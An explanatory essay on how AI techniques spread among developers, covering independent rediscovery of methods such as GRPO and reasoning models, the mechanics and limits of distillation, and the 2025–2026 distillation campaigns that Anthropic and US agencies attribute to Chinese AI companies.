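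Some discoveries may still be made only once. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. Two or more people would reach for the same apple in about 264 cases, but nobody would reach for about 368 of the apples. Likewise, one developer might keep a technique to itself for years, even in a field where duplication is common.

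### Two matches with clear dates

Many language models represent each token's position in a text as a set of rotation angles. A model trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens does badly on longer ones, partly because it has never met the angles for later positions. In June 2023 a hobbyist known as kaiokendev and four researchers at Meta separately proposed the same remedy, which is to squeeze the longer text into the familiar range. If the model was trained on $L$ tokens and has to read $L'$, position $m$ becomes

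$$m' = m\,\frac{L}{L'}$$

When the limit is raised from 2,048 tokens to 8,192, the 8,000th token gets position 2,000. The Meta researchers wrote in their paper that they had heard of the hobbyist's blog post just before releasing their own work.

Another match, from February 2024, concerns GRPO, which does without PPO's second model, known as the value model. DeepSeek's paper appeared on 5 February. On 22 February Arash Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere published a similar method, which compares each attempt's score with the average of the other attempts. If there are $G$ attempts with an average score of $\bar r$, then

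$$r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

The right-hand side is a constant times GRPO's comparison before GRPO divides it by the standard deviation. Seventeen days is very little time to copy a method, test it and write a paper. Ahmadian's group had taken the comparison from a 2019 paper, so the main part of the method had been public for years.

Nobody has counted how often AI developers find the same technique independently. Cases become known only when both groups publish, so discoveries that companies keep secret don't appear. Merton's point also applies, since a team that finds its own half-finished idea in someone else's paper will usually cite that paper instead of publishing its own version.

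### From o1 to R1

Reasoning models are the most important case and much harder to classify. OpenAI announced the first, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the steps it writes before answering. The model scored higher with more of this training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while the full o1 model solved 74% with one attempt per problem.

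OpenAI published a few complete chains of thought, in which the model tries an approach, notices a mistake and starts again. It hid the rest from users, partly for "competitive advantage". It didn't describe the learning algorithm, the training problems or how it scored the model's attempts.

Outsiders could narrow the method down but not identify it. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay written before R1 came out, sets out four possibilities. Each relies on a verifier, a program or model that judges whether an answer is correct:

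- OpenAI kept the successful attempts and trained on them as ordinary text.
- It rewarded good intermediate steps as well as correct answers.
- It used the verifier to guide a search through possible next steps, then trained the model on what the search found.
- It spliced failed and successful attempts together, so that the model learned to correct itself.

The computer scientist Alexander Rush, whose analysis the essay draws on, thought rewards for intermediate steps were the most likely answer. The essay predicted that open developers would catch up whatever the answer was, because there were only a few ingredients and limited ways to combine them.

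Other developers' reasoning models appeared over the next five months:

- *November 2024:* DeepSeek previewed a small version of R1, and Alibaba previewed QwQ.
- *December 2024:* Google released an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.
- *January 2025:* DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5 on the same day, the 20th, the subject of The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*.
- *February 2025:* xAI added a reasoning mode to Grok 3, and Anthropic added one to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

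Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

Unlike OpenAI, both Chinese companies described their methods, DeepSeek in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and Moonshot in *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025).

| | o1 | R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Reinforcement learning, details withheld | GRPO | A form of mirror descent, which limits how far each update moves the model |
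| Reward on reasoning tasks | Withheld | Rules that check the final answer and its format | Checks on the final answer |
| Worked examples before reinforcement learning | Withheld | None for R1-Zero, thousands for R1 | A warm-up set of long solutions |
| 2024 AIME, one attempt per problem | 74% | 80% | 77.5% |

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot used a value model or rewarded intermediate steps, so both methods were simpler than the one Rush had thought likely. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct answers and the right format, and the model's AIME score rose from 16% to 78% during training. The two companies couldn't have learned from OpenAI's post that such simple rewards would be enough.

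### Telling discovery from copying

A gap of four months fits both independent discovery and fast copying. Dated work from before the rival's launch is the most direct evidence of independence. DeepSeek published GRPO seven months before o1 appeared, so it didn't get the algorithm from OpenAI's launch. In that early work, though, it limited answers to 1,024 tokens and scored them with a learned reward model. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues scored answers with fixed rules and allowed 32,768 tokens, later 65,536. DeepSeek therefore had much of the method before o1, but it had published no evidence that it was training models to think at such length before OpenAI's post showed that this was worth doing.

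Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in an interview that his company had worked on reinforcement learning "from early on", according to KrASIA's *Scaling law remains valid but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*. This is weak evidence of independent discovery, because founders like to claim they were first and reinforcement learning covers much more than training a model to reason at length.

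Release dates are weaker evidence than dated experiments. Epoch AI's essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement, although Anthropic didn't release one for another five months. OpenAI, too, had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* recounts that news of the project leaked in November 2023, so rivals had ten months' notice that OpenAI was working on something like it.

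Differences in design also suggest that two groups worked separately, since a copy often shares arbitrary details with the original, such as an odd setting or a mistake. R1 and Kimi k1.5 use different algorithms and prepare the model differently for reinforcement learning, which suggests that DeepSeek and Moonshot worked mostly independently. Outsiders can't make the same comparison with o1 because OpenAI hasn't published its design.

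When two designs match, both groups may have used the same earlier work. By 2022, researchers had shown that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps, and that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt is sometimes enough to get this improvement. The Moonshot team cites Ahmadian and colleagues for its decision to leave out the value model, so it could have matched DeepSeek on that point without a leak. According to a comment on the technical primer, Lambert, then head of post-training at the research institute Ai2, also found that models trained on checkable answers began writing phrases such as "wait, let me check my work".

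Traces of a rival's outputs in a model's writing can reveal copying, but they are hard to interpret. One technique compares the words and phrases that a model uses unusually often with those that other models overuse. An Epoch AI writer notes that such comparisons could suggest DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but isn't sure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might be trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Model-written text is now common on the web, so a model can pick up a rival's style even if its developer never used the rival's product.

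### OpenAI's claim about DeepSeek

In late January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times it had proof that DeepSeek had built its models by distillation, training them on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of this but gave no details. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) noted that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed specific evidence. A few days earlier, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had credited DeepSeek's success to new ideas built on other people's published work.

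Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek write that they trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say they didn't intentionally include OpenAI-generated text in the final phase of pre-training. So although R1-Zero learned to reason without worked examples during reinforcement learning, it may still have started with some skill that came indirectly from OpenAI.

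DeepSeek denied training R1 on OpenAI's examples, and two outside researchers found the denial fairly persuasive, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said he couldn't be completely sure it was true, but other laboratories' attempts to replicate the training method suggested to him that it works well enough without OpenAI's examples.

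Replications can show that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's outputs, but they can't show that it didn't use any. They are also weaker evidence if the base model was trained on many ChatGPT answers. A better test starts from a base model finished before o1-preview's release in September 2024. If reinforcement learning still produces long, self-correcting reasoning, o1's outputs can't be the reason, although outputs from older OpenAI models might be.

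OpenAI's secrecy about o1 slightly weakens its claim, at least for reasoning. Because OpenAI hid the full chains of thought, ordinary customers could collect only answers and summaries, which are much less useful for teaching a model to reason. DeepSeek could still have worked out the reasoning method on its own and used OpenAI's outputs for other purposes, such as improving R1's writing. Settling the question would probably require OpenAI's account records and DeepSeek's training data, neither of which is public.

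Based on the public evidence, DeepSeek most likely took the goal from OpenAI's o1, built on public methods, including its own, and found the working combination by experiment. If so, the discovery was only partly independent, but it was not copying in the sense OpenAI alleged.

### Rebuilding from a known result

Biology offers a clearer example of rebuilding. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won by a wide margin at CASP14, a competition to predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which had come second, then set out to build a similar system.

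According to Epoch AI, Baker's group knew only the outline of DeepMind's approach. The group knew that AlphaFold 2 compared related protein sequences, used attention (the Transformer's central mechanism), predicted the structure in a single trained system and had a component whose predictions rotated along with the protein. It didn't know the detailed architecture, loss functions or training tricks, which DeepMind published on 15 July 2021, the same day the paper on Baker's system, RoseTTAFold, came out.

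RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how closely predicted protein shapes match real ones, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, according to figures Epoch AI read off a chart. Epoch AI also estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much compute. A small but very experienced team had reproduced much of the advance within seven months, working from an outline of AlphaFold 2 and its score. The remaining 10-point gap roughly indicates how much DeepMind's unpublished details added.

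### What secrecy can still delay

A leader can't stop rivals from running their own experiments. It can, however, conceal that a goal is reachable, and this affects how many rivals try. Suppose ten rivals could find a technique, and each one that works on it has a 10% chance of succeeding within six months. If the leader's launch prompts all ten to try, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

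If the leader keeps the result secret and only three rivals are working on the problem, the chance falls to 27%. But after two years, those three have made the equivalent of twelve attempts, and the chance rises to 72%. The percentages are invented, and real attempts aren't independent, since rivals read the same papers and can all overlook the same idea.

To conceal a technique this way, a company has to give up the revenue and publicity of a launch, and the leaks about OpenAI's project show that word can get out anyway. Rivals also may not have needed o1 to find the technique. DeepSeek was already using reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and might have tried longer answers on its own a few months later.

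In the leader–follower equation, wholly independent discoveries count as the follower's own research, $a$, rather than diffusion, so closing other channels doesn't reduce them. For example, two followers might both be 6 units behind a leader that gains 1 unit a month, with one making 0.2 units of its monthly progress through its own research and the other making 0.6. If the leader halves both followers' diffusion rates, after six months the gap grows to 8.0 units for the first follower but only 7.1 for the second.

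## How training on a rival's outputs works and what it transfers

A follower can skip some of the work of rediscovery by training its own model on the answers a leader's model gives. AI researchers call this distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. A rival can do something similar from outside, but with less information.

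### The original method

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name while all three were at Google. They wanted to transfer what a large, slow network had learned to a small, fast one. A network that classifies images gives each possible answer a score, $z_i$, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

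The temperature, $T$, is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a network scores a handwritten 2 as 10 for "2", 4 for "3" and 1 for "7". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. At 5, they are 68%, 21% and 11%. The more even probabilities make it clear that this 2 looks more like a 3 than a 7, which the label "2" alone doesn't show.

The student learns from both the softened probabilities and the correct labels. Its loss is a weighted average:

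$$\text{loss} = \lambda\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i\Big) + (1-\lambda)\big(-\ln q_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

In the first term, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the raised temperature, and the term is smallest when they match. The second term uses the student's probability for the correct label at a temperature of 1. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the first term's weaker influence on training at higher temperatures. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a low weight on the second term.

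On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. With the large network as its teacher, the small one made 74. In another experiment, the images used for distillation included no 3s. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after its bias against answering "3" was corrected. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when shown other digits.

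A language model does the same kind of classification at every step, when it selects the next token from its vocabulary. A developer distilling its own model can therefore train the student on the probabilities of every possible next token at each step.

### What a rival can do with text alone

Companies that sell access to their models don't give customers all these probabilities. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert argues that what people now call distillation is really training on synthetic data, meaning text written by a model. It has four steps:

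1. *Collect prompts.* They should cover the skills the student lacks, and it helps if a program can check the answers.
2. *Sample answers.* The rival sends each prompt to the teacher, often several times.
3. *Filter.* It discards answers that are wrong, repetitive or badly formatted.
4. *Fine-tune.* It trains the student to predict the teacher's answers one token at a time.

If $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the answer's token at position $t$, the loss in the last step is

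$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote.

Training on sampled answers is closely related to minimizing the original loss. If the teacher gives one word a 70% chance and another 30%, the original method trains the student on both numbers, while a single sampled answer contains only one of the words. Over many samples, the two words appear in a ratio of 70 to 30, and the average loss approaches the sum in the first term of the original formula, with a temperature of 1. A rival can therefore recover some of the missing information by collecting more text. Filtering tilts the sample towards the teacher's successes, so the student learns from answers that are right more often than the teacher's usual output.

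DeepSeek used text-only distillation on its own reasoning model, R1, and described it in *DeepSeek-R1*. It sampled several answers to each reasoning prompt from an intermediate version of the model and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. With about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, this came to 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens:

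$$804{,}745 \times 5{,}355 \approx 4.3 \text{ billion tokens}$$

Mathematics and code accounted for about 92% of the tokens. DeepSeek trained six student models on the data, four based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and two on Meta's Llama, with two or three passes each. DeepSeek reports only ordinary fine-tuning on text, although Epoch AI describes the experiment as using R1's full probabilities. Fine-tuning on text makes the results more relevant to a rival, which could have done the same with any teacher model whose reasoning it could read.

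### The R1 students

DeepSeek tested the students on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and four other benchmarks. MATH-500 has easier mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Codeforces, a site for programming contests, gives a rating instead of a percentage.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
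|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 2029 |
| Qwen student, 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 1691 |
| Qwen student, 14B | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1481 |
| Qwen student, 7B | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 1189 |
| Qwen student, 1.5B | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 954 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% | 759 |

The smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics and on Codeforces but did much worse on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so the 32-billion-parameter student takes up about a twentieth of the memory but needs nearly as much compute per token.

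The students' scores depended on the choice of starting model as well as its size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student scored 70.0% on AIME, slightly below the Qwen student with less than half as many parameters. It did better than that Qwen student on GPQA Diamond, scoring 65.2%.

Citing a study published in July 2026 in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, Hindustan Times reports that a small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after DeepSeek trained it on the 800,000 examples. The article doesn't name the study or the test, so these scores can't be compared with those in the table.

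DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps, during which it generated more than five million attempts, at 512 per step. ByteDance and Tsinghua's improved version of reinforcement learning, described earlier, reached 50%.

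### Why reasoning traces matter

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a student model can learn very little from it about how to solve the problem. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, may be thousands of tokens long and shows which approach the teacher model tried, where it detected a mistake and how it recovered. A model trained only by reinforcement learning has to produce such steps by chance before training can reward them.

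Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, measured how much the traces add. They sent one teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then trained one set of students on the traces and answers and another on the plain answers. With 1.3 million general prompts, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 66.3% on open-ended mathematics when trained with traces and 45.0% without them. A 3-billion-parameter student trained with traces scored 55.4%, higher than the 53.6% of a 14-billion-parameter student trained without them.

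Those comparisons hold the student's size fixed but not its compute. The traces were 5 to 20 times longer than plain answers, so training on them took more compute, and students that learned from them also wrote longer answers. When Boizard and colleagues compared students with equal training compute, larger students trained on plain answers usually did at least as well as smaller ones trained on traces. On open-ended mathematics, for example, a 7-billion-parameter student with plain answers matched a 1.5-billion-parameter one with traces and took 1.6 times less compute to train. Traces became competitive mainly on open-ended tasks and in students with at least 7 billion parameters. Even there, using traces for a quarter to a half of the training examples gave most of the benefit.

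Leading closed developers now hide full reasoning traces, the most useful text for training, but rivals can still see the explanation that the model writes for the customer. *When Internalization Fails* (2026) tested several shorter substitutes for full traces and found that the text a teacher model writes after it finishes reasoning gave the best balance of accuracy and length, better than summaries with the same number of tokens. The final explanation is therefore still useful training text for a rival that can see nothing else.

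### Style or ability

In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley warned, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, that distillation mostly copied the teacher model's style. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's, but tests of ability showed little or no narrowing of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered well. The models had learned to sound confident and well organised without becoming more accurate. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from building better base models.

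Results from training on reasoning traces weaken this conclusion considerably. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, gave R1 all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and kept every answer, including the roughly 15% that were wrong. Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on these traces raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 16.8% to 61.2%. Three models that other teams trained from the same base, using reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems, scored between 27.3% and 50.6%.

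The student had picked up R1's style, often writing "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", which the base model hardly used. To check whether it had learned anything more, Hu and colleagues prevented it from writing these words. Its AIME score fell to 50.3%, so three-quarters of the gain remained. When it couldn't write "wait" in English, the student sometimes switched to Chinese phrases that expressed doubt or introduced another approach. Banning the words therefore didn't remove the habit of changing course, which probably produced much of the gain. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026), the published version of the team's work, also attributes the improvement to more flexible reasoning.

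It is less clear whether traces teach a model new skills or help it use skills it already has. The base model in Hu's experiment solved 46.9% of the 2024 AIME problems when it had eight tries at each, so it could already solve many that it usually got wrong. But the student averaged more than that on a single try, and reached 82.7% with eight. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern in the 7-billion-parameter R1 student, which consistently beat its base model however many tries both had. Models trained by reinforcement learning, by contrast, solved only problems that their base models could sometimes solve.

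*ReJump* (2025), however, found that on MATH-500 and the Game of 24, a number puzzle, each solution the R1 students tried was less likely to succeed than one from the base model. The students still got more problems right because they tried more solutions, and more varied ones, before answering. This is a real improvement in ability, but it works best on problems where a model can recognise a correct solution.

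The 2023 students had weaker base models and learned from answers without long traces. Those differences are more likely to explain their failure than a lack of data. If the traces in Hu's experiment were about as long as the student's own AIME answers, the whole set came to about 13 million tokens, less than a tenth of the largest amount Gudibande's team used.

### Small students and narrow gains

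Students can lose general ability as they gain a special one. In a second experiment, Boizard and colleagues used only mathematics prompts, then tested the students on both mathematics and general open-ended questions:

| Student's parameters | Mathematics: plain answers | Mathematics: traces | General: plain answers | General: traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.5% | 9.2% | 31.8% | 8.2% |
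| 1.5B | 36.5% | 39.7% | 50.8% | 38.3% |
| 3B | 45.5% | 57.5% | 59.8% | 48.6% |
| 7B | 59.6% | 73.6% | 66.5% | 60.4% |
| 14B | 66.3% | 81.3% | 70.8% | 69.2% |

Training on reasoning traces made the smallest student worse at everything. The 3-billion-parameter student gained 12 points in mathematics but lost 11 on other tasks, while the largest kept nearly all its general ability. Training on plain answers to mathematics prompts did much less damage, so the long traces must have caused most of the loss. Small models often wrote long traces that repeated the problem or followed dead ends.

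A very strong model may therefore be a poor teacher for a small one. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small models learned better from shorter, simpler chains of reasoning, or from a mixture of short and long ones. Lambert adds that even a good teacher's outputs sometimes make a student model worse for reasons researchers don't expect, so using them well takes research.

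Factual knowledge is also harder to pass on than a method of reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter student scores 3 points lower than R1 on MATH-500 but more than 9 points lower on GPQA Diamond, which requires scientific knowledge. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on tests of factual recall. A few billion tokens of mathematics and code can't cover all the factual knowledge in a large teacher model.

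The choice of prompts also limits what transfers. *Skill-Aware Data Selection and Fine-Tuning for Data-Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) selected 1,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to target a student's weak skills. Training on these examples beat random selection by about 1.5 points on mathematics, and the gains were concentrated in the skills the examples emphasised. A developer can therefore aim directly for a good benchmark score. However, training on Hu's 920 AIME problems also helped with other subjects, raising a student's score on GPQA Diamond from 34.9% to 60.0%.

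### How much text it takes

The R1 students used 4.3 billion tokens, but later work suggests that training on mathematics alone takes far fewer. *Harnessing Negative Signals* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 131,000 traces, including incorrect ones so that it learned what to avoid. The student scored 83.1% on MATH-500, about the same as DeepSeek's student of that size, which trained on about three times as many mathematics examples (about 395,000) and six times as many examples overall.

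Rivals may have collected much more than this. Anthropic says the Chinese developer MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models. Epoch AI assumes at least 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each, or 100 billion tokens, which is 23 times as many as DeepSeek used for its student models. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens.

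These totals probably overstate the useful text. Anthropic says the exchanges mostly concerned agents and coding, where a conversation can include long customer-supplied files and program output. A rival model can learn Claude's skills only from the part Claude wrote. Still, Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. For comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens, and he considers a set ten times that size reasonable.

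### What the student still has to do itself

Distillation starts from a capable base model. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, while three passes through DeepSeek's examples total about 13 billion tokens, less than 0.1% as many. The R1 students got most of their language and knowledge from Alibaba's training. A follower without a strong base model would have to train or download one.

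A student model that only imitates also gets no practice correcting its own mistakes. The teacher's traces show how to recover from the teacher's errors, but the student will make different ones. Reinforcement learning provides this practice because the student learns from its own attempts. Another company's model can't generate those attempts, and Lambert says generating them makes up most of the cost of reinforcement learning. He therefore expects distillation to become harder to rely on as the best models need more of this training. According to Hindustan Times, American developers now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024.

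A developer with full access to the teacher can use a more efficient method called on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and the teacher's probabilities show, token by token, where the student should have written something else. *Fast and Effective On-Policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) found that the openings of answers carried the strongest training signal. Training only on the openings matched the full method with 2 to 40 times less compute. A rival could use this method with an open-weight teacher, but not with a closed model if it sees only the model's text.

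Distillation and reinforcement learning work well together. DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on the models it distilled from R1, but expected that adding it would improve them substantially. Hu and colleagues also argue for combining the two, because a student model that already tries varied approaches gives reinforcement learning more to reward.

Distillation doesn't strictly limit a student to its teacher's level. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the company's larger Opus model, and Lambert attributes much of this to internal distillation from versions of Opus. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter student that scored 88.5% on the 2024 AIME, above R1's 79.8%. R1 wasn't its teacher, so this doesn't show a student beating its teacher. The student could also write up to 102,400 tokens per answer, against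 32,768 for R1. The result does show how quickly a very small model can reach a once-leading mathematics score.

### How much compute it saves

Producing reasoning traces takes much less compute than developing a model's ability to reason in the first place. DeepSeek used about 5,000 chip-hours to create the fine-tuning data for R1 and 101,000 for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. An outside rival would have to pay the teacher model's developer for its outputs, but it would also avoid the larger expense of the reinforcement learning.

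Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold for broad capabilities. On MATH, it found that the models distilled from R1 matched the scores of ordinary models with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute. On GPQA Diamond the saving was only several-fold, which is why Epoch AI distrusts estimates from a single benchmark. It also considered Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. In a third comparison, human voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model plausibly has several times fewer parameters.

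These cases use different measures (pre-training compute, training tokens and parameters), and none isolates how much compute a follower saves by distilling a rival's model. Epoch AI calls the evidence weak and doubts that distillation saves enough to offset a tenfold compute disadvantage. It still considers distillation the most convincing explanation of how developers with little compute keep up.

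Lambert is more sceptical and doesn't consider Claude's outputs crucial to the post-training of leading Chinese models, whose developers already have good reinforcement learning systems. He agrees that distillation can give a large boost in an area where a developer has no training pipeline of its own, and calls it a shortcut to more compute for companies that can't get enough chips. The R1 experiments can't settle this disagreement, because they started from models with little or no training in long reasoning. A student that already reasons well has less to gain than those models did from another 800,000 traces of the same kind. It would benefit more from examples of skills the leader's model has only just learned.

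## The distillation campaigns of 2025 and 2026 and the defences against them

Between January 2025 and September 2026, American complaints about distillation grew from one company's claim about DeepSeek to a joint warning by three government agencies about six Chinese companies. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic. It can count the requests that reach its own servers, but it also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls that would hinder them.

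### From one company's claim to a government warning

OpenAI offered no public evidence when it accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in January 2025. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, the interface that customers' software uses to send requests to a model. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Google described similar attempts on Gemini.

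Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, gave the first detailed count. The company attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each roughly one prompt and one reply, to three Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers had gone through resellers.

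MiniMax and Moonshot mostly wanted examples of coding and of agents using tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and those grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the developers through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases through other companies that had seen the same behaviour on their platforms.

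Anthropic found MiniMax's distillation campaign while MiniMax was still training the model that the campaign was meant to improve. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. A follower can start distilling a new model the day after its release, whereas one that relies on papers or new hires may wait months to learn the leader's latest techniques.

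The American government then took up the complaint. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign yet, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

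On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, the agencies said these companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, they called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

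### Anthropic's September figures

Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave new counts for five companies. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
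| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The five minimums add up to about 190 million. Hindustan Times gives the total as more than 180 million in five months. But the minimums cover different periods, and DeepSeek's covers only two weeks, so the five companies may well have collected more over the whole five months.

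Adding the 28.8 million exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June to the 151 million would count many exchanges twice, because most of the 28.8 million fall within the period covered by the larger figure. The 16 million from February are separate.

Anthropic accused seven companies and the agencies accused six, with five named in both documents. Only the agencies named StepFun, and only Anthropic named Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic gave no new count for SenseTime or MiniMax. It says both got transcripts from the resale market, SenseTime by buying records of other people's conversations with Claude and MiniMax by setting up its own reseller through a shell company. Anthropic would find such exchanges hard to attribute because they start as ordinary customers' requests.

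DeepSeek's figures changed most between the two reports. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert judged that the 150,000 exchanges reported in February would have a negligible effect on the company's next model and probably came from a small team. By July, DeepSeek was averaging nearly six times that many exchanges a day.

### What the counts measure

Some exchanges helped the labs develop their models without becoming training examples themselves. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its traffic in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct coding sessions, tidy conversations and grade answers. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and advance its research on model design. Work like this saves a follower time and compute, but it passes on less of Claude's ability than training on millions of full solutions would.

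Some of the exchanges began with the Chinese companies' own customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved at least some of the results for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. The relayed material included footage from Chinese surveillance cameras and working passwords for a Russian government database. If Anthropic is right, some people impressed by Kimi on Moonshot's service were really using Claude. Evaluators who ran the published weights on other companies' servers would have been testing Kimi itself.

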